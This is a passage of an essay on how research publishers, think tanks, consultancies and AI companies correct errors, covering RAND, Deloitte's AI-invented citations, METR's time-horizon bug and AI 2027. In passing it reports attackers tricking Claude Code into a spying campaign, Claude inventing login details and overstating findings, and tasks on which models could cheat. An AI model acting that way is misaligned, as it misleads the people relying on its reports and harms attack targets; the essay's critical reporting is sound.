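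Revising a preprint is easy, and the 6,018 withdrawals for critical errors show that thousands of authors have been willing to admit serious mistakes. That is an achievement, given how much authors fear retraction in journals. But an easy process only helps if the author wants to make the correction. Toner-Rodgers did not file the withdrawal form even after MIT told him to, and because he was the paper's only author, no colleague could file it for him.

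In the spring of 2026 a development economics journal retracted another of his papers at the request of a co-author. The co-author, who was the corresponding author, said that key results could not be independently verified. Brunet (2026), in *23 More Academic Scandals*, quotes the journal's notice, which gives this reason. The journal did not act quickly, since MIT had disowned the preprint more than ten months earlier.

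MIT disowned the preprint less than five months after it appeared on arXiv, whereas journals typically take about two years to retract an article. But one famous paper is a poor guide to preprints in general. MIT said that it acted partly because of the paper's prominence, and it might not have issued a public statement about one that few people had read. Almost 19 weeks also passed between Elkan's email and MIT's statement, well over the National Academies' 12-week target for journals.

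The total number of withdrawals does not measure how long each error stood or how many errors were never corrected, so it cannot settle the question. The case for preprints is strongest when honest authors find their own mistakes, because they can warn readers the same week. When an author refuses to act, arXiv's administrators can step in, but they had no published deadline for doing so, and in this case a university had to bring the matter to them.

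## Retractions by think tanks and consultancies

A think tank can take down a report faster than a journal or arXiv can, because it owns the website and needs nobody else's consent. If it gives a reason, it has retracted the report, and people who relied on the report can work out which of their own claims to drop. If it removes the report without explanation, they can't tell whether the numbers were wrong, a client objected or the text contained something confidential. RAND, a large American research institute whose many subjects include AI, has done both.

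### RAND's report on cannabis shops

RAND's best-documented retraction concerned crime, not AI. In September 2011 it published a study of medical marijuana dispensaries in Los Angeles. A city ordinance had taken effect on 7 June 2010, and at least some of the more than 400 illegal dispensaries had shut down. The researchers, led by the health economist Mireille Jacobson, compared crime reports from the ten days before that date and the ten days after. They found a 59% increase in crime within 0.3 miles of a closed dispensary compared with the area around an open one. They acknowledged a large margin of error, but suggested that dispensaries might reduce nearby crime because they usually have guards and cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rand retracts report on pot clinics and crime*.

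The finding was awkward for the city attorney's office, which had argued in court that dispensaries attracted crime. Two of its lawyers, Jane Usher and Asha Greenberg, complained that the researchers had failed to "obtain or accurately report the available crime statistics". According to Retraction Watch's *Report on pot and crime goes up in smoke as RAND retracts it*, RAND took the report off its website while it looked into the criticisms, and a spokesman openly explained why. Supporters of the dispensaries accused RAND of giving in to political pressure.

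The lawyers were right about the data. Jacobson's team had used CrimeReports.com, a website that collects figures from about 1,200 law enforcement agencies. They believed the Los Angeles Police Department was one of them, but the site had data only from the county sheriff and other agencies, so the study of crime in Los Angeles left out every crime reported by the city's police. Greg Whisenant, the head of the company behind the website, said that nobody at RAND had contacted him, and that the researchers should have noticed "a huge pocket of no crime data". One internal and one external peer review had also missed the gap.

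RAND retracted the study on 24 October, about two weeks after taking it down. In its press release (RAND, 2011), RAND named the study, identified the missing police data as the main problem and said that nobody could validate the findings for now. Debra Knopman, a RAND vice president, called the episode "a rare failure of our peer review system".

This is close to what COPE and NISO ask of journals. The notice has a title, a date and a specific reason, and anyone can read it. Taking the report down during the inquiry was also a bit like an expression of concern, although a journal would have left the text up so that readers could judge the criticisms.

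RAND's follow-up was weaker. Usher and Greenberg had also objected to the short time frame and to the assumption that the dispensaries had closed. RAND was still considering these points when it retracted the study, and they don't appear in the notice. RAND promised a new analysis with police data, which Usher expected to fail because nobody could establish which shops had been open. In December 2013 RAND added to the press release that it no longer planned to publish one, but didn't explain why.

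### What a low retraction rate means

Knopman told the Los Angeles Times that RAND issued about 300 reports a year and that she could recall only one other withdrawal in the previous decade. That makes two in about 3,000 reports, or roughly 7 in 10,000. Venturini and colleagues put the rate for journals at about 3 in 10,000, so RAND's rate looks about twice as high.

The comparison is weak. With only two cases, a 95% confidence interval for RAND's rate runs from about 1 to 24 in 10,000, which easily includes the journal rate. Knopman was also speaking from memory and may not have known about every withdrawal in RAND's other divisions. The figures show little more than that RAND, like journals, very rarely withdrew anything.

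A low rate could mean that RAND makes few serious mistakes, or that few people find them. If 3 of the 3,000 reports had a fatal error, RAND's two withdrawals dealt with most of them, but if 30 did (1%), it missed 28. RAND's figures aren't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

Journals have the same problem. STAT's *Mistakes Happen in Research But Corrections Often Don't* (2023) attributes it partly to editors lacking the resources to handle the allegations they receive. Think tanks may not receive many allegations, since the volunteer sleuths concentrate on journals. The dispensary study had unusually motivated readers in the city's lawyers, who had a stake in the result and knew that the city's police kept crime statistics. An equally basic mistake could remain for years in an AI report that offends nobody in particular.

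### Withdrawal without a reason

A link to a report that RAND has withdrawn may now lead to RAND's three-sentence page *Publication Withdrawn*. RAND explains there that in "exceedingly rare cases" it may withdraw a product to uphold its research standards, or for "other reasons" that make the product unsuitable for circulation. It gives an email address for questions.

RAND's generic withdrawal notice doesn't give the report's title, authors or date of withdrawal. Readers also can't tell whether the report fell short of RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) or was withdrawn for another reason. Searches find no public list of withdrawn titles, so outsiders can't easily check how rare these cases are. RAND does keep outdated brochures separate, under *Publication Retired*.

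Saying little can be justified, for example when a report accidentally revealed personal or classified information and a detailed notice might send people looking for old copies. Even then, RAND could follow NISO's advice to journals and keep the title and authors' names online, with a date and a statement of whether the findings were at fault. RAND may still issue a press release when an error is serious, as it did in 2011, but the generic page has no link to one, and readers with a saved PDF never see that page.

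The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has replaced its report *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* with a newer version. The report's original address now leads to a one-line notice that it "has been updated", with a link to the new version. This is better than a silent edit because readers learn that something has changed, but they don't learn what, when or why, and the old text is no longer there to compare. On arXiv, both versions would be easily available. The update may have been routine, but an official who had quoted the first version would have to find an old copy to be sure.

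### Written policies on corrections

Think tanks publish much more about their independence than about their mistakes. The policy summary of Brookings, a large Washington think tank, covers donors, conflicts of interest, plagiarism and bribery. It bans fabricated or misrepresented research, provides a hotline for reporting misconduct, and requires staff to check anything an AI model produces before including it in their work. The summary has no rule for correcting or retracting a report, and its misconduct rules wouldn't cover a mistake like RAND's, which was not misconduct.

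Brookings also gives its scholars "the final word on their research". That protects them from donors who might want a different conclusion. But it doesn't settle what would happen if an author refused to retract a report that everyone else at Brookings thought was wrong. Brookings's separate quality review policy may deal with this, but the public summary doesn't.

Searches found no corrections policy at CSET and no erratum to any of its reports. CSET may still have an internal rule or fix some errors, but a reader who spots one has no published procedure to follow.

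About 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its rules, published as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), contain no procedure for errors found after publication, though they accept that some sources will not be peer reviewed. They do cover disagreements before publication. An advisory panel, mostly of government nominees, comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, Bengio decides, and those who still differ can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The rules were meant to be revised before later editions, but the only change recorded on the web page that hosts them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), is a new list of panel members in July 2025.

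The UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) carries a notice that the publication "was withdrawn" because the report has moved to its own website. The page's history records added translations but no corrections. Searches also found no erratum to the 2025 or 2026 edition, though any recent one would probably be on the new site. The closest thing to a correction came two days after the launch of the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), when Bengio's office reissued its press release with an "update for completeness".

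It is hard to believe that such a long report, covering so fast-moving a subject, contained no factual errors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, has had a written procedure for errors since May 2011. A fact sheet, IPCC (2024), explains how it works:

- Anyone who thinks they have found an error reports it to the IPCC's secretariat, which tracks the case.
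- The current leaders of the relevant working group decide by consensus whether to act, and involve the chapter's lead authors where appropriate.
- If they can't agree, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who did not help to draft the passage.
- The IPCC posts any erratum on its website and tells the person who complained what it decided.

The procedure covers only mistakes that the writers could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to add later research or argue for a new interpretation. AI safety reports need this distinction because much of what they say about AI models' abilities was right when written but is out of date within months.

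IPCC's *Errata* publicly lists corrections by report and date, including July 2022 corrections to its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change. The IPCC still largely judges its own errors, because outside experts get involved only when its leaders disagree. An organisation does not have to be as large as the IPCC to have a written rule on corrections. RTI Press' *Editorial policies*, from the publishing arm of an American research institute, include a section on errata that covers substantive changes to published documents.

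### Deloitte's refund

A consultancy's client has more power than a think tank's readers, because it can demand a refund. Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, gave a client in Australia a partial refund in 2025.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte delivered a short statement of assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report in July. On 22 August a journalist told the department that an academic had found serious errors in the references. The report cited two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, but she had confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title to support a point about designing modular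 software. According to the academic, the real article argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained a made-up quote from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

Letters and emails in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), disclosed under Australia's freedom of information law, show much of what happened next. Deloitte at first told DEWR that the errors were badly transcribed citations, but on 2 September it told the Department of Finance that generative AI had probably contributed to them. Staff had used it to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, whereas DEWR had agreed to AI tools for analysing code. DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that nobody had told her department about the role of AI.

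In a letter dated 8 September, she demanded that Deloitte correct both documents, supply a statement about the changes that DEWR could publish, and correct the record with the Department of Finance. She also demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte repaid over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract, which is a sanction that journals cannot impose on authors.

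Deloitte sent the corrected documents on 26 September, five weeks after the journalist's enquiry, and DEWR published the new report on 3 October. DEWR's website notice, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". A note inside the PDF, which the programmer Simon Willison copied on his blog (Willison, 2025), also acknowledged errors in the citations. The notice for the shorter statement of assurance gave no reason for replacing it.

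In a covering letter to DEWR marked confidential, Deloitte described more extensive changes than the website did. It had rewritten its summary of the court case, edited both documents for grammar and structure, and added a passage on the use of AI to the methods section. According to the letter, this passage covered the technical analysis for which DEWR had approved AI, not the citations, where AI had apparently caused problems. Deloitte also sent copies with the revisions marked, in an email headed "Not for distribution".

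Those copies would have helped readers judge Deloitte's claim that the corrections did not affect its findings. The claim is plausible for much of the review, since citing a nonexistent law book has no bearing on whether a computer system follows its business rules. It is less convincing where the report relied on legal or academic sources. If Carney's article was supposed to justify a design principle, that principle lost some of its support; otherwise, the citation served no purpose. Rishniw had warned that the errors risked undermining the substance of the analysis. Deloitte's own chief risk officer oversaw the "independent review" that preceded the corrections.

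In an October letter to DEWR, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", but did not specify what had been corrected.

The contract protected the client much better than it protected anyone else. Deloitte wrote in the original version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) that the document was only for the Australian Government and that "we accept no duty of care to any other person or entity". A welfare recipient or researcher who relied on it could complain, as the academic did, but had no contract to enforce. The client may not want much publicity either. Rishniw expressed concern in her letter about the reputations of both the department and Deloitte,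 though her department did ask for a statement it could publish.

There was a similar case to the Australian one in Canada. Fortune (2025) reported in November that a Deloitte report, which had cost a government there about a million dollars, appeared to contain fabricated research. Nobody had yet said publicly whether there would be a refund.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

In 2026 South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy because it contained invented references. The Cabinet had approved the draft, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who had built software to find invented citations, noticed at least four that did not seem to exist, according to Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*. After the press took up the story, an internal review confirmed the problem, according to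 the African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*.

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft AI policy on 26 April, 16 days after its publication. *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. Rest of World quotes Malatsi as saying the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. According to iAfrica, this is the first time a government has formally withdrawn an official document over content invented by AI.

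Malatsi said he was withdrawing the draft AI policy, but because he gave the reason, this was closer to a retraction. He also went further than Deloitte and DEWR, who kept their report in circulation and replaced the bad references. Withdrawal made sense because the draft was out for public comment, and people can hardly assess the evidence for a policy if a tenth of its academic sources do not exist. It also spared them from spending weeks on a text that the department would have to revise. A journal editor might still have hesitated between withdrawing the draft and correcting it, since a false footnote does not make a proposal for regulating AI a bad one.

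Language models can invent references because they can predict what a convincing citation would look like without looking up a source. These inventions are unusually easy to catch. Charlotin needed no confidential data or special knowledge of South African policy, and a civil servant with a search engine could have done the same check before the draft reached the Cabinet. The Next Web notes that nobody had verified the references by then. RAND's missing police data were much harder to spot from the published text, because every source in the study could be real and the result still wrong. Software like Charlotin's may therefore lead to many more corrections of references without doing much about errors like RAND's.

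The withdrawal may not change South Africa's plans much. The draft built on an August 2024 policy framework that remains in place, and in *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), the law firm Fasken expects the government to keep broadly the same approach once it has dealt with the citations.

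## Corrections by AI companies and evaluators

AI companies and the evaluators who test their models publish on their own websites, so they can correct a report as easily as RAND can, and they sometimes do it within a day. They can also change a report without telling anyone, so what readers learn about a mistake depends on what the publisher chooses to disclose.

### Notices, changelogs and silent edits

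A dated correction gives the day of the fix. A changelog is a dated public list of changes to a document or dataset, and it often mixes corrections with additions and spelling fixes. A silent edit is a change of substance, such as changing a number or softening a claim, that the publisher makes without notice.

Silent edits are hard to study because an edited page looks the same as an unedited one. To detect an edit, a reader needs an older copy, perhaps from a web archive or a colleague's downloads, and a reason to compare the two. arXiv keeps older versions, but for a page on a company's website, the reader usually has to rely on luck or on the company to get one.

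A good notice contains five things:

- the old text, so that people who quoted it can recognise the mistake in their own work
- the new text
- the date, which shows which version someone else was reading
- the reason, because a slip of the keyboard and a faulty method call for different amounts of suspicion about everything else in the report
- the effect on the conclusions, even if there isn't one

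The date and a description of the change are enough to disclose an edit, but readers need the other details to decide how to respond to it.

### Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced in a blog post, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), that it had stopped a spying campaign run largely by AI. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking roughly thirty companies and government agencies and had broken into a few of them. According to the post, the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack.

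The next day Anthropic added a note at the bottom of the page correcting the phrase to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The two rates differ by a factor of several hundred or more. At three requests per second, an attacker needs about 17 minutes to make 3,000 requests, rather than the second or so implied by the original wording.

Someone probably introduced the mistake while condensing the longer report. The full version, which Anthropic released under the same title, already gave the peak as "multiple operations per second", so the investigators seem to have had the right figure all along. Fortune (2025) quoted the new wording on the day of the correction.

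Anthropic's note gives the old text, the new text and the date, so anyone who had quoted the wrong figure could see what to change. It doesn't explain how the mistake happened or whether it matters to the rest of the post.

The correction to the attack's speed could have mattered, because Anthropic used that speed as evidence. The full report says the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". That conclusion probably still holds, since a few requests per second is faster than anyone can type and the report has other evidence. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness while its human operator spent two to ten minutes. But right after the corrected phrase, the blog post still calls the speed "simply impossible to match" for human hackers. Anthropic could have added a sentence to the correction note saying whether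 it had reconsidered that claim.

The blog post and the full report also differ in ways the note doesn't mention. According to the post, AI performed 80–90% of "the campaign". The report's summary applies that figure to "tactical operations", meaning the hands-on work, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. The report partly supports the post, since it also estimates the humans' share at 10–20% of total effort. Still, the broader version is the one that gets repeated, as in the PC Gamer headline *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

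Claude's mistakes also look smaller in the blog post. According to the post, Claude "occasionally" invented login details or passed off public information as secret, while according to the report it "frequently overstated findings". The post is more careful about the identity of the attackers, giving the attribution as a high-confidence assessment, while the report states it as fact. Anthropic may consider all of these fair paraphrases, but anyone who checked the post against the report line by line to find the request rate would also have found these differences.

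### The penalty in METR's model

The evaluator METR made a more technical mistake in a calculation behind one of the best-known charts in AI. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. To estimate this, METR gives the model 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. The model tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures.

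In a research note published soon after the correction, METR set out the formula for that curve. A model's chance of completing a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. If $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. A larger $\beta$ means that success drops off more steeply as tasks get longer.

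The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so $\beta(\ln h - \ln t)$ must equal $\ln 4$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, that is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. The slope makes a big difference:

| Slope | 80% horizon, if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
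|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 minutes |
| 0.6 | 71 minutes |
| 0.8 | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 1.0 | 3 hours |

METR meant to choose $h$ and $\beta$ for each model by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the observed results as probable as possible. (Similar tasks form families, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight.) Until 3 March 2026, its program was actually maximising something else:

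$$C \times (\text{log-likelihood}) - \beta^2, \quad \text{with } C = 10$$

Statisticians call the extra term regularization, and they often add one deliberately to keep a curve from fitting random noise in the data. Here it made every curve slightly too flat, because a slope $\beta$ closer to zero than the data supported gave a better total.

Flattening the curve raised the 50% horizons of strong models. These models succeed at most of the tasks, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data mainly determine the left side of their curves, where success is high. A flatter curve has to move to the right to keep predicting success on the short tasks, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. For example, if the data fix a model's success rate on one-hour tasks at 82%, its 50% horizon is 12 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 14.3 hours with a slope of 0.56. (The real fit is a compromise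 across all the tasks, but it moves in the same direction.) Weak models fail at most tasks, so their curves moved to the left and the penalty tended to lower their 50% horizons. It generally lowered 80% horizons for both weak and strong models.

METR fixed the problem by raising $C$ to 100,000. It kept the penalty in the code because that was simpler, but the data now outweigh the penalty so heavily that it has no practical effect.

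### The size of the mistake

According to METR, the fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that led the chart at the time, fell 17%, from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon rose slightly, from 1 hour 3 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes. Putting those figures into the formula gives a slope of about 0.53 before the fix and 0.60 after it, as expected after removing a penalty on steep slopes.

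Two and a half hours is small next to the uncertainty that METR already admitted. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, reported the new estimate two days after the fix. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and said she didn't take the specific number literally. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, while the old estimate was only 1.2 times the new one. In Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result to something like eight or 20 hours. (He also gave the estimate as "I think, 14 and a half hours", the figure from before the fix, in an article published a month after it.)

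That comparison slightly understates the mistake, though, because the interval describes mostly random error, which can push one model's estimate up and another's down. The penalty raised the estimates for the strongest models and had less effect on the older ones, so it made progress look faster than it was. In January METR had estimated that horizons since 2023 were doubling every 131 days. At that pace, an estimate that is 21% too high puts a model about five weeks ahead of where it should be. That isn't much, but people use the chart to judge whether progress is speeding up, and a one-sided error in the newest models' estimates can mislead them.

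### How METR told its readers

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated list of updates beneath its chart. The entry for 3 March 2026 reads, in full, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." This is better than a silent edit because METR dated the correction and acknowledged the mistake. But the entry doesn't give any old or new figures, so someone who had cited 14.5 hours would not learn from it that the number had changed, or by how much.

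The research note supplied most of what was missing. It gives the faulty formula, the reason the results changed, and a chart comparing every model before and after the fix. It also examines other possible problems, on the sensible ground that one clear mistake may mean there are more. Together, the entry and the note meet all five requirements, and METR's analysis code and data are public, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. However, readers have to find the note themselves because the entry doesn't link to it, though adding a link would have taken METR almost no effort.

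METR also openly acknowledged the mistake in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February and lists "a modelling error correction" alongside the research METR published. This is roughly what Randy Schekman's committee at the National Academies had in mind when it wanted scientists to treat honest corrections as normal.

Five weeks earlier, in late January, METR had changed its figures in a more useful way. *Time Horizon 1.1* moved the tests to new software and expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. A table shows the old and new estimates side by side with their confidence intervals. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both changes are much bigger than any in March. METR also kept the old series online under its own name and explained that it had re-estimated only 14 of 33 models,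 partly because some of the others were no longer available.

METR also made corrections in this new version. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could cheat, or the scoring had errors. Readers can see the total effect of the update but not how much of it came from fixing faulty tasks. METR added 73 new tasks at the same time, so I doubt that anyone could separate the effects of the fixes and the additions exactly. Corrections often become hard to see in this way, because a publisher can include them in an upgrade and describe the result, usually accurately, as an improvement.

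### Where the measurements stand

The time horizons remained imprecise after the penalty was corrected. In its research note, METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data, and several changed the result for Claude Opus 4.6 more than the mistake had. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting different curves lowered it by up to 35%.

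METR tested the standard curve by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails at very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks, as the penalty did. Some of the distortion therefore remains without the penalty, and it can't be fixed by changing a single line of code.

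The human times are another weak point, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In its note, METR calculated that allowing for errors in these times might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR had also ignored people who attempted a task and failed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could do this work because METR shares its data, but could not test for one possible bias without more of it.

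METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. The statistician William Fithian dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs. He found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same on the chart.

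By May 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the models' abilities. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and recorded the warning in its list of updates. In November METR published a further update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

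### Changelogs in system cards

Anthropic puts a changelog at the front of some of its system cards. The Claude Opus 4.5 *System Card* (2025) has an entry dated 24 November 2025 about ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning built from small visual puzzles. Some of the puzzles are public, but the semi-private ones are a fairer test because a developer can't easily train a model on them.

The original card stated that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but Anthropic had used a reshuffled mixture that also included the public test puzzles. The card's chart showed scores on the public test set, so the model might have seen those puzzles in training even though the card said it hadn't. Anthropic replaced the chart with semi-private scores reported by the ARC Foundation, which runs the test.

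This entry is good because it includes the old claim, the true one, the date and the page. It also addresses the effect on the results, since Anthropic states that it did not train on the semi-private set. One sentence is confusing because Anthropic describes "all reported numbers" as semi-private scores just after explaining that the earlier chart used public ones. Presumably Anthropic meant the numbers in the corrected card.

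The entry is also easy to overlook. The admission about training data is a sub-point under the replacement of a chart, in a list that also includes a new section on a web-browsing test and, a day later, a corrected typo in a caption. Listing every small change is useful because it makes an unlisted one look more suspicious. But the list would help readers more if it separated minor errors from those that could change their minds.

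The changelog for Claude Mythos Preview is less informative. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) on 7 April and revised it the next day. The company corrected two typos in model names, changed a label to distinguish its own version of a capabilities index from the public one, and removed a quote that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. The entry for the removed quote names the section but does not include the quote's wording.

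The remaining entry concerns Eleos AI Research, an outside group whose findings appear in the card. Anthropic "corrected" those findings in two sections to match the latest version of the group's report. Readers can't tell from the entry what the findings had been, whether they became more or less favourable, or whether Anthropic had misreported them or merely used an older draft. Anthropic disclosed the change, but anyone who had relied on those sections would still have to find the first version of the card and compare it with the second to learn what changed.

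Copies saved by other people can help readers detect changes to a report. On 11 April someone converted a downloaded copy of the Mythos card to plain text and posted it on GitHub. That copy already included the corrections of 8 April, so readers can't use it to recover the original wording, but they could use it to check whether Anthropic changed anything later. A company could make these comparisons unnecessary by keeping every version on its own site, as arXiv does.

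None of these changelog entries identifies who found the mistake. Knowing whether the company or an outsider found it would help readers judge the company's own checks.

### New verdicts in risk reports

A company can also revise a judgement by publishing a new edition. Anthropic's risk reports assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2026 the company rated the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as very low. It raised the rating to low in the 14 August edition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

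The models had changed between February and August, so the February rating could have been right when Anthropic published it, even though the August rating was higher. The IPCC makes the same distinction between mistaken and outdated findings when it refuses to treat later research as grounds for an erratum. But the higher rating could also mean that Anthropic had underestimated the risk in February, which would give anyone who had relied on the earlier report reason to doubt its methods as well as its conclusion.

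The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on sabotage into numbered claims. One concerns what to expect from earlier models and from training, and another concerns the results of alignment tests, including a finding of "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". A later edition could easily explain a change in the case by going through the same claims and stating which ones are weaker, and whether new models or new evidence about old models weakened them.

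New editions can also reveal facts about the past. The August report disclosed that contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the filters against bioweapons were off. If any of those months fell before the February edition, that edition gave readers an incomplete picture of the company's safeguards. A dated note on the February edition, linking to the disclosure, would reach people who still cite that edition and have no reason to open the August one.

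## When authors and critics disagree about what counts as an error

When Anthropic published a new risk rating, readers were unsure whether the old one had been wrong or had only become outdated. Forecasters often cause this confusion because they are supposed to change their numbers as they learn more.

It helps to separate four kinds of revision:

- a fixed bug, where the author meant to do one thing and the code or arithmetic did another, as with METR's stray penalty
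- a changed assumption, where the author carried out the plan correctly but has since thought better of it
- new data, which nobody could have used at the time
- a disagreement left standing, where the author has considered a criticism and rejected it

Only a bug clearly calls for an erratum, because the author and the critic agree on what the result should have been, and a notice can give both the wrong figure and the right one. A figure based on an old assumption still shows what that assumption implies, and some readers may prefer it, so it is better to publish a new version and keep the old one beside it. New data doesn't make an old forecast a mistake. If the author and the critic still disagree, there is no agreed correction to print. The author can link to the critique, but issuing an erratum would mean conceding the argument.

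### A forecast of superhuman coders

The forecast behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has gone through all four. *AI 2027* describes how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The authors report that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

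In the supplement *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". They meant an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every research engineer it employs.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons into the future. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years, while Jurkovic guessed six weeks. They then adjusted the date for cost and for how much AI would help with AI research.

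The time needed to get from 15 minutes to 10 years depends heavily on whether the doublings get faster. At 2,000 working hours a year, the increase requires about 16 doublings. These take roughly six years at a constant pace, but only about three if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to this faster "superexponential" growth, and 10% to growth that slows down.

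In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast. One complaint was that the doubling times on the superexponential curve add up to a finite total:

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in April 2025 would reach an infinite horizon in early 2029, as would one that started at 15 minutes.

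Titotal also objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had barely justified the 10%, and that a simple three-parameter curve fitted the past just as well but produced a very different forecast. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), titotal accused them of choosing "one very narrow slice of the possibility space" without showing that it was the right one.

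Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes but rejected the main conclusion. They paid $500 each to titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson. On the nanosecond objection, they replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable rather than with time. That is a fair defence of using such a curve, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 10%, and they admitted that they hadn't spent much time considering other curves.

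### The bug

The clearest mistake concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. In a typical run of the model, AI was making progress 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland meant to interpolate only the extra speed, the part above 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiplier should therefore have been

$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

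but the code interpolated the whole multiplier:

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

Research in the model ran 64% faster than intended at the halfway point. Fixing the formula made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

Titotal had noticed the symptom by running the model backwards. For earlier years the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean AI tools had slowed researchers down, but Lifland and Jurkovic thought the tools had helped a little. A test like this takes little time, and the authors later said they would have caught the bug if they had run one before publication.

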